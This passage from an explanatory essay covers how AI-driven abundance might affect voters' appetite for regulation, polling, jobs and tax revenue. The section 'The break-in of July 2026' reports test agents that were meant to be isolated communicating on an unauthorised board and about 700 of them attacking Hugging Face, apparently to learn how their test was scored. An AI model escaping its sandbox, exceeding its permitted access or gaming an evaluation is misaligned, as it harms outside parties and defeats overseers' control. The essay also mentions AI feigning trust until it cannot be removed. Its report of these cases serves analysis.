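Jedlička argues that people could also resist in ways other than voting. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, so a loss of control in one place would not necessarily spread everywhere.

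But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička expects AI to create supporters as well as opponents. Everyone whose job or business depended on AI would have a reason to defend it. If AI made most households richer, its supporters could easily outnumber the people it had harmed.

Davidson's last main point is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. To detect such a problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether people can still understand new laws. These measurements would be most useful early, because if governments wait for conclusive evidence, the difficulty of replacing AI may grow faster than the evidence.

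## Whether richer people want more regulation of AI

Governments are more likely to act on weak early evidence if voters push them to. Economists have reason to expect voters to push harder as they grow richer, because extra money matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much as before. If that is right, a society that reached abundance first would become more careful with AI. But a boom would also give people reasons to leave AI companies alone, and voters may not behave like the people in economists' models.

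### How much risk people would accept for more money

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) calculates how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend, and how quickly extra spending loses value as they get richer. Jones, who later co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

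A small example shows how much depends on the value of extra spending. Count today's consumption as 1 and being dead as 0, and suppose that life at today's income is worth 5 units of wellbeing. Two common formulas for how wellbeing changes with consumption, c, are:

logarithmic: wellbeing = 5 + ln(c)

bounded: wellbeing = 6 − 1/c

Both formulas put wellbeing at 5 today. With the logarithmic formula, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 units, however rich people already are. With the bounded formula, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25, and no amount of money can raise wellbeing above 6.

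Now suppose an AI would double everyone's income but might kill them all immediately. The gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of death is below this limit:

highest acceptable risk = wellbeing gained by doubling ÷ wellbeing after doubling

With the logarithmic formula, the limit today is 0.69 ÷ 5.69, or 12.2%. Once people are eight times richer, another doubling raises their wellbeing from 7.08 to 7.77, and the limit falls to 0.69 ÷ 7.77, or 8.9%. With the bounded formula, the limit is 9.1% today and falls to about 1% once people are eight times richer, because another doubling then adds only 0.06 units of wellbeing.

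The same formulas show what people would pay for regulation. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a strict law would cut that chance to 4% but make everyone poorer. The table gives the largest share of income that people would give up for the law. It includes a third formula, 7 − 2/√c, which also has a ceiling but approaches it more slowly.

| | 5 + ln(c) | 7 − 2/√c | 6 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
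| Risk accepted for a doubling, today | 12.2% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Risk accepted for a doubling, when eight times richer | 8.9% | 3.2% | about 1% |
| Income given up for the law, today | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Income given up for the law, when eight times richer | 7% | 16% | 33% |

Richer people want more safety whichever formula is right, but they might want slightly more or much more. In the last column, they would give up a third of their income and still consume more than five times as much as people do today.

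The choice between the formulas depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the first formula, 1.5 for the second and 2 for the third. If it is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people get. Economists estimate it from behavior such as how people save and how much they choose to work, and 1.5 is a typical result. These estimates come from ordinary changes in income, so they are an unreliable guide to how people eight times richer than today's Americans would value extra money.

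Jones applies the same reasoning to an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. It is worth running for as long as

growth per year ÷ risk per year > value of a year of life, in years of consumption

At first the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so a planner acting for everyone would start using the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to their spending, until the right side reaches 10. With logarithmic wellbeing this takes 40 years, during which people become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2 it takes four and a half years, consumption rises 57%, and the risk is 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the left side would be 5 and the planner would never use it.

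If wellbeing has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk of extinction. Jones finds that infinite consumption would justify a one-time risk of about 7% with a coefficient of 2, and 2.6% with a coefficient of 3.

Medicine is the main exception. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people could expect to live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with a coefficient of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra possessions do, so people who already had everything they wanted might accept more risk from AI if it offered them longer lives. If they also cared a lot about future generations, who would live longer too, the acceptable risk would be above 90%. Few people would accept those odds, which suggests that the calculation leaves out something they care about. Jones mentions one possibility: many people think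 human extinction is much worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, but the formulas give the two equal weight.

The formulas also leave out control. They include only consumption and survival, so they imply no loss for someone who expects to live comfortably under the rule of AI. Richer people would want more protection from gradual disempowerment only if they valued control itself, or thought that losing it would eventually leave them dead or poorer.

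### Whether growth could pay for safety

In some economic models, pollution follows a similar pattern, called an environmental Kuznets curve. It rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call safety "a luxury" and argue that the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation could follow the same path.

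In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The risk of catastrophe each year is

risk = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people use all of it, the risk doubles. But if they consume only as much as before, x falls to a half and the risk is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. Growth therefore lets a society become safer if it is willing to give up some of the gains.

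The simulation starts in 1949, when two superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war, and assumes growth of 2% a year. For about a century the planner gives up nothing for safety, because people would rather have the money. The yearly risk of catastrophe reaches 0.1% today and peaks at nearly 0.18% about 25 years from now, then falls as people become rich enough to give up some money for safety. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, from today on, is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

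Stopping technology at today's level would be fatal in this model, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years and eventually to near certainty. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and could easily be high.

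Long-term survival also requires a coefficient of risk aversion above 1. With logarithmic wellbeing, where the coefficient is exactly 1, people never become willing to give up enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

Expecting to be rich can have some of the same effect as being rich. If people know that life will be much better in 30 years, they have more to lose from a catastrophe today, and the planner tightens safety rules before they become richer. Abundance might therefore increase support for regulation even if it came after humans lost control of AI, as long as people believed beforehand that it was coming and that they would share in it.

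This is probably the best argument that getting rich first would make people safer, but it has several weaknesses when applied to AI. One is timing. At 2% growth, safety doesn't become worth paying for until the planner has waited another 25 years. Christiano estimates a 10% risk of AI takeover within a single year, which is a hundred times the yearly risk in the simulation, and nobody can get much richer in a year. A planner who believed Christiano would start paying for safety much sooner, but because of the danger rather than greater wealth.

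Another weakness is that the argument concerns technology as a whole. If AI advances while methods for controlling it don't, growth may just bring the danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the possibility that inventing a technology is dangerous but living with it afterwards is safe. In that case, stopping would be the safest choice, and faster growth could either raise or lower the total risk. Building the first superintelligence might well be dangerous in this way.

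*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, criticises an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. According to a forum *Summary* of that paper, he objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers the objection.

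The model also leaves out competition between countries. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A country that would give up a third of its income for safety might still refuse to slow its AI companies if it thought another country would overtake it. President Trump has cited competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down.

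Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulating AI, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict rules sooner. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk, though they cite research finding that governments fall far short of this.

### Waiting to find out whether AI is dangerous

People may have good reason to go slowly even if they never get richer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that doesn't know whether a new technology will be disastrous and may be unable to stop using it if it is. The model's planner values an extra euro equally whether people are rich or poor, so none of the planner's caution comes from people being richer.

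In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average and causes damage worth one to five times the output of each industry using the technology. Half of those industries can't switch back. The planner therefore lets the technology into the least dangerous industries first and waits. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

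Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that a more powerful technology also does more damage when things go wrong, and because a few years' delay loses only a small part of the long-run benefits when these are enormous. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

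Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, for example, while everyone else suffered the harm to democracy. A tax on each use could correct this if the government knew how much harm each industry might do. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a fixed period and let the others adopt it freely.

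The planner's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. This makes sense for a danger that strikes at random, but it would be a bad mistake with an AI that was waiting until people couldn't remove it, as in *AI 2027*, where trust grows with every week that passes without a betrayal. Voters who had enjoyed ten prosperous years with AI might relax in the same way, just when their wealth made it easiest to be careful.

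### Why a boom could make voters less careful

The planner in these models weighs everyone's gains and losses, while a voter mostly notices their own, many of which would change during a boom.

If a new safety law made AI companies' shares fall by 20%, someone with a quarter of a €200,000 pension in those shares would lose €10,000 and see the loss the next morning. The law might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but everyone would get that benefit whether or not they owned shares, and nobody would see that the law had prevented one. As more people own AI shares, more voters will be in this position.

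Workers could have similar reasons. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, electricians and builders earn a third more than they would without AI, and they might not welcome a law that slowed AI down. A patient whose doctor relies on AI, or a town whose budget depends on a data centre, could also lose from stricter rules.

A boom could equally create opponents of AI. In the same scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers has no job, and a laid-off accountant may want rules even if national income is at a record high. AI accidents could also frighten people who are otherwise doing well.

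In Jones's model, people with little money gain more from growth, so they should be willing to take more risk for it, while rich people should be cautious. If the benefits of a boom went mainly to shareholders, they would have the most reason to fear a catastrophe, but also the most money at stake in the companies that might cause one.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said so, while 27% called the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The polling centre's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

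The pollsters asked how important several goals were for the government. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most also thought economic growth was highly important. Nobody had to choose between growth and control, so the answers don't show how much growth people would give up for control.

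Other polls that worded the question differently gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Another 16% weren't sure, which may explain why fewer people were content with the pace than in the AP-NORC poll. In a late May survey by YouGov (2026), majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

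In November 2026, Our World in Data, a research site, compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. It also reported that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac University poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider small, so the poll doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

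People who want more regulation may not trust the government to provide it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters polled thought AI use was moving too quickly, and 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would handle it better, so a voter who wants stricter rules has no obvious party to vote for.

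So far, using AI more has not made Americans like it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November (1,090 respondents). The share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that opinions had become more negative as use increased. Seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs.

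People's opinions don't seem to have changed because they feel better informed. In Quinnipiac University (2026), 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) also found both heavier use and scepticism in June. About a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, but more people expected AI to harm them than to help them.

This is some evidence that familiarity alone doesn't create trust, but it is little evidence of how a boom would affect opinion. People can use a free chatbot every day without becoming noticeably richer or losing much if it disappears. Furman estimates that the AI boom had barely raised American GDP by the third quarter of 2026, so all these polls measure what people think before abundance.

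Most people also don't seem to expect abundance soon. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various kinds of office work, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, GDP in 2030 came out about 8% higher than without AI, and employment in office and professional jobs came out 4% lower. People who expect a modest gain for the economy and fewer jobs have little reason to be enthusiastic about AI.

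Opinions may change quickly once money is involved. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support dropped to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest worry for 29% of respondents, and job losses for 21%.

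If $60 a year can turn more than a third of a data centre's supporters against it, a few thousand dollars a year from AI might win over many of its critics. But people often mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, so gains might have a weaker effect. A survey could test this directly by telling a random half of respondents that AI would soon double their income, then asking everyone how strictly the government should regulate it. Even then, people may not accurately predict how they would feel if they were rich.

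### Missing jobs and the economists' letter

Americans may be seeing the harms of AI before the benefits. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists AI as a possible cause, but other changes since the pandemic could explain some of the gap, and a comparison with the old trend can't separate their effects from AI's.

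The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, which could weaken the political reaction. When a company lays off 5,000 people on the same day, those workers know who is responsible and can protest together. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications can't tell whether AI took the job. But the young adults who would be looking for those first jobs were also the most worried in Quinnipiac's poll.

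In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, signed a four-sentence open letter about AI's economic impact. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. The signatories think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, with large gains in living standards but large-scale job losses. They call on leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI".

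The letter shows that many economists want governments to prepare before the gains from AI arrive. It doesn't propose any particular law, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. It is mainly about jobs and prosperity, so it isn't evidence that economists as a group fear losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, called for the outcome to be decided democratically rather than left to market forces.

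### The break-in of July 2026

An unusually clear example of AI systems acting outside human control came the same month. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

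This was much closer to what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. It was not a loss of control in the sense used here, since people could still stop the agents and change the system. But it showed that a large group of agents could cooperate in ways their developer hadn't intended, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

Federal and state governments acted within months. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both used existing powers. A court could make OpenAI pay or change its practices, but rules for every developer would normally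 require new legislation.

By October, leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, Ortutay and Sanders report. Trump resisted, and data centres became an issue in major races before the midterm elections. The break-in was only one possible reason for this, along with jobs, electricity prices and the speed of progress.

Public opinion about the pace of AI had hardly changed. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll published in October. The questions differed, which could hide a small shift, but there is no sign of a large one. Most people who were going to worry about the speed of AI may already have been worried. Or an attack on a website that most Americans don't use may have seemed remote, and its main effect may have been on officials and companies.

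### Earlier booms and crises

American financial law fits the idea that regulation tightens after crises and loosens during booms. After the crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed, Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933. It repealed most of that separation in 1999, near the peak of the dot-com boom. Congress passed new laws in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, and in 2010, after the financial crisis. If AI regulation followed this pattern, abundance would weaken it until something went badly wrong.

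Drug safety followed a similar course. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The country was in a recession, so people didn't need to be rich to demand protection, only to know that a product had killed people and that a law could stop it from happening again.

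Environmental law is the best case for the opposite view. The United States passed its first strict national limits on air pollution in 1970, after two decades in which average incomes had grown by more than half. Higher incomes may have made many voters more willing to pay for clean air than their parents had been. But voters could also see the smog, and a large oil spill had covered Californian beaches the year before, so visible damage may have persuaded them that they needed rules.

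Well-known cases like these tend to be the ones in which a law was passed. A fair test would also count the accidents that Congress ignored and the booms in which it regulated anyway. In these cases, the bank failures, the poisoned medicine and the smog left Congress as powerful as before, so it could still pass a law after the damage was done. An AI accident could also lead to a law if it were serious enough to alarm voters and small enough to leave them in control. But if the first disaster that rich and contented voters noticed came after humans had permanently lost control, their willingness to pay for safety would come too late.

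## What happens to government revenue

Governments need money to enforce safety rules and to provide an income for people who lose their jobs to AI. In rich countries, most government revenue comes from taxing people's work. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls bring in roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax about a tenth. European countries rely more on consumption taxes such as value-added tax (VAT), but they also collect a great deal from wages.

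When an AI replaces a clerk, the government no longer collects taxes on the clerk's wage. The money that went to the wage becomes profit for the employer or the AI company, or lower prices for customers. Governments tend to tax profits more lightly than pay, so they could lose revenue even if total income stayed the same.

### How revenue can rise and still fall behind

The example below roughly follows the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030. GDP without AI is set at 100, and the tax rates are illustrative.

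| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 |
| Labour share | 60% | 45% |
| Wages | 60 | 59.4 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 17.8 |
| Tax on capital income, at 15% | 6 | 10.9 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 28.7 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 24% | 21.8% |

The government collects a fifth more money, but its revenue is a smaller share of the economy. The extra revenue is 4.7, which would not be enough to make up the office workers' losses. Korinek and colleagues calculated that doing so would take about 9% of GDP, which is 11.9 here. To pay for the transfer without cutting other spending, the government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15% to about 25%.

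If wages disappeared, revenue would fall to 15% of GDP. GDP would then have to reach 160 for the government to collect as much as it would without AI. A very large boom could therefore make up for the lost revenue at current tax rates, but a moderate one might not.

Employee pay and benefits fell from about 58% of US gross domestic income in 1970 to roughly half today. This measure leaves out the self-employed, which is one reason it is lower than the 60% in the example. In an economy of about $30 trillion, each percentage point that moves from pay to profits is $300 billion a year, and would reduce government revenue by $45 billion at the example's tax rates. AI probably explains little of the decline so far, since most of it happened before companies used AI much.

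### Four scenarios for American debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how AI would change the federal budget over 30 years if Congress left its policies largely alone. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. They then add faster growth in productivity, the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital.

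| Who gets the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers displaced | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to current income | 0.5 points | none | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| The richest fifth | 0.5 points | none | +16% | 126% of GDP |
| The richest fifth, while others lose jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | +16% | 126% of GDP |
| Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 1 point | 6% | +35% | 126% of GDP |

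Debt ends up lower than in the official projection in all four scenarios, but higher than it is today. Very little of the improvement comes from tax. In the scenario where everyone shares the gains, debt is 39 percentage points lower than projected, and higher revenue accounts for only 2 of those points. About 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, retirees' pensions rise with prices rather than wages, so they would give retirees no share of the boom.

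Dynan and colleagues suspect that some of this improvement is an illusion, because Congress has for decades kept revenue and much of its spending roughly steady relative to GDP. If it continued to do so, by raising spending or cutting taxes as the country got richer, much of the saving would disappear.

Inequality alone doesn't hurt the budget in these estimates. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households, so the government collects more when the gains go to them.

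Whether the gains are pay or profits matters more. Growth speeds up twice as much in the last scenario as in the others, yet debt falls no further than when the richest fifth receive a mixture of pay and profits. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income. They put the tax rate at 10% on ordinary returns from new investments, and at 28% on exceptional profits and income from existing assets. An equal mix of the two gives 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. If the government collected 25.9% instead, debt would be 81% of GDP, which is 94 percentage points lower than projected.

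These changes are slow compared with the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where GDP grows almost as much in under four years as it does here in 30, leaving Congress far less time to rewrite the tax code.

### Payroll taxes can disappear before profits replace them

Suppose an American insurer employs 1,000 clerks at $60,000 each. Payroll taxes of about 15% bring the government $9 million a year, and the clerks also pay income tax. The insurer replaces them with AI that costs $20 million a year, which saves it $40 million.

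If the insurer keeps the $40 million as profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in $8.4 million, slightly less than the payroll taxes did. But if it spends the money on new computers and deducts the full cost immediately, it pays no tax on the saving that year. The AI company might spend its $20 million on computing and make no taxable profit either. The government also has to support the clerks. Some of the lost tax may be collected elsewhere, such as on a chipmaker's profits, but not necessarily in the same year or country.

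An AI company can grow quickly without becoming a dependable source of corporate tax. Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply, but it has committed tens of billions of dollars to computing and data centres, and such costs reduce taxable profit. A company that spends everything it earns on growth can avoid much of the corporate tax for years. American companies can also deduct past losses from most of their later profits.

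Shareholders may become rich in the meantime without paying much tax. They owe nothing on a rise in the share price until they sell, and if they keep the shares until they die, their heirs generally owe no income tax on the gain up to that point. Governments collect income tax from AI companies' well-paid staff, but the taxes of a few thousand engineers can't replace those of millions of office workers.

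A government could borrow until the profits became taxable. This might be sensible if lenders believed the growth would last, but borrowing would probably cost more. The Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does.

### Taxing spending, then taxing machines

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, describes how governments could replace taxes on work if AI and robots can do practically all valuable work. In their analysis, the best kind of tax changes as AI takes over first production and then much of consumption. Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios.

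| Economy | Main tax | Supporting tax |
|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | Labour income | Consumption and capital income |
| AI does most of the work, but people still use most of the output | Consumption | Capital income |
| AI does most of the work and uses a growing share of the output itself | AI capital | |

A consumption tax would reach people who live on wealth rather than wages. Korinek and Lockwood prove that if its rate stays constant, it has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth at the following rate:

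equivalent rate = consumption tax ÷ (1 + consumption tax)

With a 25% consumption tax, the equivalent rate is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. A nurse who earns €1,000 can buy goods worth €800 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20% of the wage. Someone who owns €1 million in shares can also buy 20% less with them, even if they never work.

The tax also doesn't favour spending money today over investing it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer it to a tax on the normal return to capital, which is the minimum return that makes an investment worthwhile. If an investor needs a 6% return to build a data centre, a tax that leaves only 4% might stop the project. But if the data centre earns 20%, the government can heavily tax the extra 14 points, which economists call a rent, without changing the decision to build.

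Rents are hard to identify in practice. An AI company that earns a 20% return may have dozens of failed competitors, and investors might not have taken the risk if they had expected the government to tax away most of the gains. Rents from a monopoly on a valuable dataset, or from land beside a power station, are easier to identify and tax.

A consumption tax also leaves owners with much of their power. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays almost no tax until they spend the money, but can immediately use the companies they own to influence politics. Dynan and colleagues cite limiting this power as one argument for higher taxes on capital, though such taxes would also reduce investment.

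Even a consumption tax would eventually fail if AI systems used most of the output to build more AI, because there would be little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing crop, because taking more today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

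Suppose AI capital is worth 1,000 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on that capital brings in 40 in the first year and reduces growth to 16%. A 15% tax brings in 150 but reduces growth to 5%. After about 13 years, the lower tax brings in more money each year. People who needed support in the first year would prefer the higher one.

The calculation assumes that people can still choose the rate and collect the tax. But if the economy mostly produces things for AI, people may have lost control of the AI systems. If those systems had to agree to the tax, people could ask for Korinek and Lockwood's 4% but not enforce it.

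### Countries that import AI

If a Portuguese accounting firm replaces ten people with an American AI service, Portugal loses the income tax and social security contributions on their salaries. The AI company may report the profit in the United States or in a country with lower taxes. Ireland's accounts already include huge profits that belong to foreign companies. Digital businesses can move profits especially easily because much of their value is in software and other intellectual property, which they can register almost anywhere.

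Portugal could raise its corporate tax, but the AI company might have no taxable profit there. Dynan and colleagues point out that unless countries coordinate, a higher tax on capital raises less money and harms growth more, because investors can go elsewhere.

Consumption taxes work better here because a Portuguese household is still in Portugal when it pays for AI. Korinek and Lockwood suggest using existing VAT or sales-tax systems to tax AI services that people buy for their own use. They would exempt business use at this stage, because taxing it would raise the cost of producing everything else. The government could instead collect the tax when the accounting firm's customers pay their bills.

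But people can pay a consumption tax only if they have money to spend. If Portuguese workers lose their wages and foreign shareholders receive the profits, both of Portugal's main tax bases shrink. A country that earns much of its income from call centres or outsourced office work could be worse off still, because its foreign customers could replace its workers with AI and stop paying the country anything. World output might boom while such a country became less able to pay for schools or for supervising AI.

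### Whether AI profits could pay a basic income

A universal basic income gives everyone a regular payment whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The payment would still leave a single person slightly below the poverty line. Replacing existing benefits would save money, but some of the poorest people would lose more than they gained.

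*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) considers a smaller payment of $12,000 a year for adults only, which would cost about 11% of GDP. Nayebi concludes that existing taxes on AI profits could pay for it once AI was five to six times as productive as earlier automation. AI would reach that level around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled only every ten years.

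This result can't be right at today's tax rates. In Nayebi's model, the money available for the payment, as a share of GDP, is

public share of profits × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP

Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, based on what American companies actually pay in federal tax, and suggests that operating costs might take 50–60% of gross profits. With those figures, raising 11% of GDP in public revenue would require capital's share to be between 150% and 190% of GDP. Capital can't receive more than all of national income, but Nayebi's threshold formula doesn't cap its share at 100%.

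The idea is more plausible with higher taxes. Nayebi also considers a public share of one-third, which would require capital to receive 66–83% of GDP. That could happen if AI did most of the work. But the money would have to be in addition to the taxes companies pay today, which already fund other things.

Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund if a few companies dominate AI, because weak competition leaves larger profits to tax. People would pay for some of those profits through higher prices. The government would have a reason to protect the companies' dominance, because breaking them up could reduce everyone's basic income.

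### Public ownership of AI companies

Norway and Alaska invest oil money in public funds, and several politicians and companies want to do something similar with AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund that would pay dividends directly to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so they don't commit the company to much.

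OpenAI later discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and pointed out that the government would then have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a much larger stake by making the largest AI companies hand over 50% of their stock in a one-time transfer, according to Fortune (2026). The public fund holding the shares would have votes and seats on company boards. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough for an annual dividend of $1,000 per American, Tom's Hardware reports. The transfer could face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

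Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. A company that loses money is unlikely to pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. Even if the fund could make the payments forever, they would be a twelfth of Nayebi's basic income. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay about $100 per person.

Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in public ownership of shares over higher taxes. A new Congress can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give away shares that belong to the public. Companies also work hard to avoid tax so that they can pay their shareholders more, and a public fund would be one of those shareholders.

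But somebody would have to define an AI company and decide who votes the public's shares. If the government borrowed to buy the shares, taxpayers would lose money when the price fell. Buying after a boom had begun might also be too late to capture much of the gain, since investors bid up share prices as soon as they expect large profits.

Countries without large AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones. Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among those that have begun to plan AI-focused funds, according to Fortune. Owning shares would not give a country the power to tax or regulate the companies, but it could give its citizens some of the profits that had replaced their wages.

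AI companies have also offered some money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, and announces $350 million in further investments, including $200 million for research and trials. The money could pay for useful experiments, but $350 million is about a dollar per American.

### Revenue before and after people lose control

If abundance comes first, governments have time to see where the money is going and change their taxes while they can still enforce them. They could use the revenue to support displaced workers, which would make it easier to slow AI down if it became dangerous. But they would also come to depend on AI for revenue. In the earlier example, taxes on capital supply a quarter of revenue without AI, and half after the boom with the capital tax at 25%.

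Public ownership creates the same problem. If a new safety law reduced AI share prices by 20%, a public fund holding $7 trillion of AI shares would lose $1.4 trillion, and millions of voters might expect smaller dividends. A fund that held a broad range of companies would lose less, and the government could pay dividends from a reserve in bad years. These precautions would be easier to adopt before people began to rely on the money.

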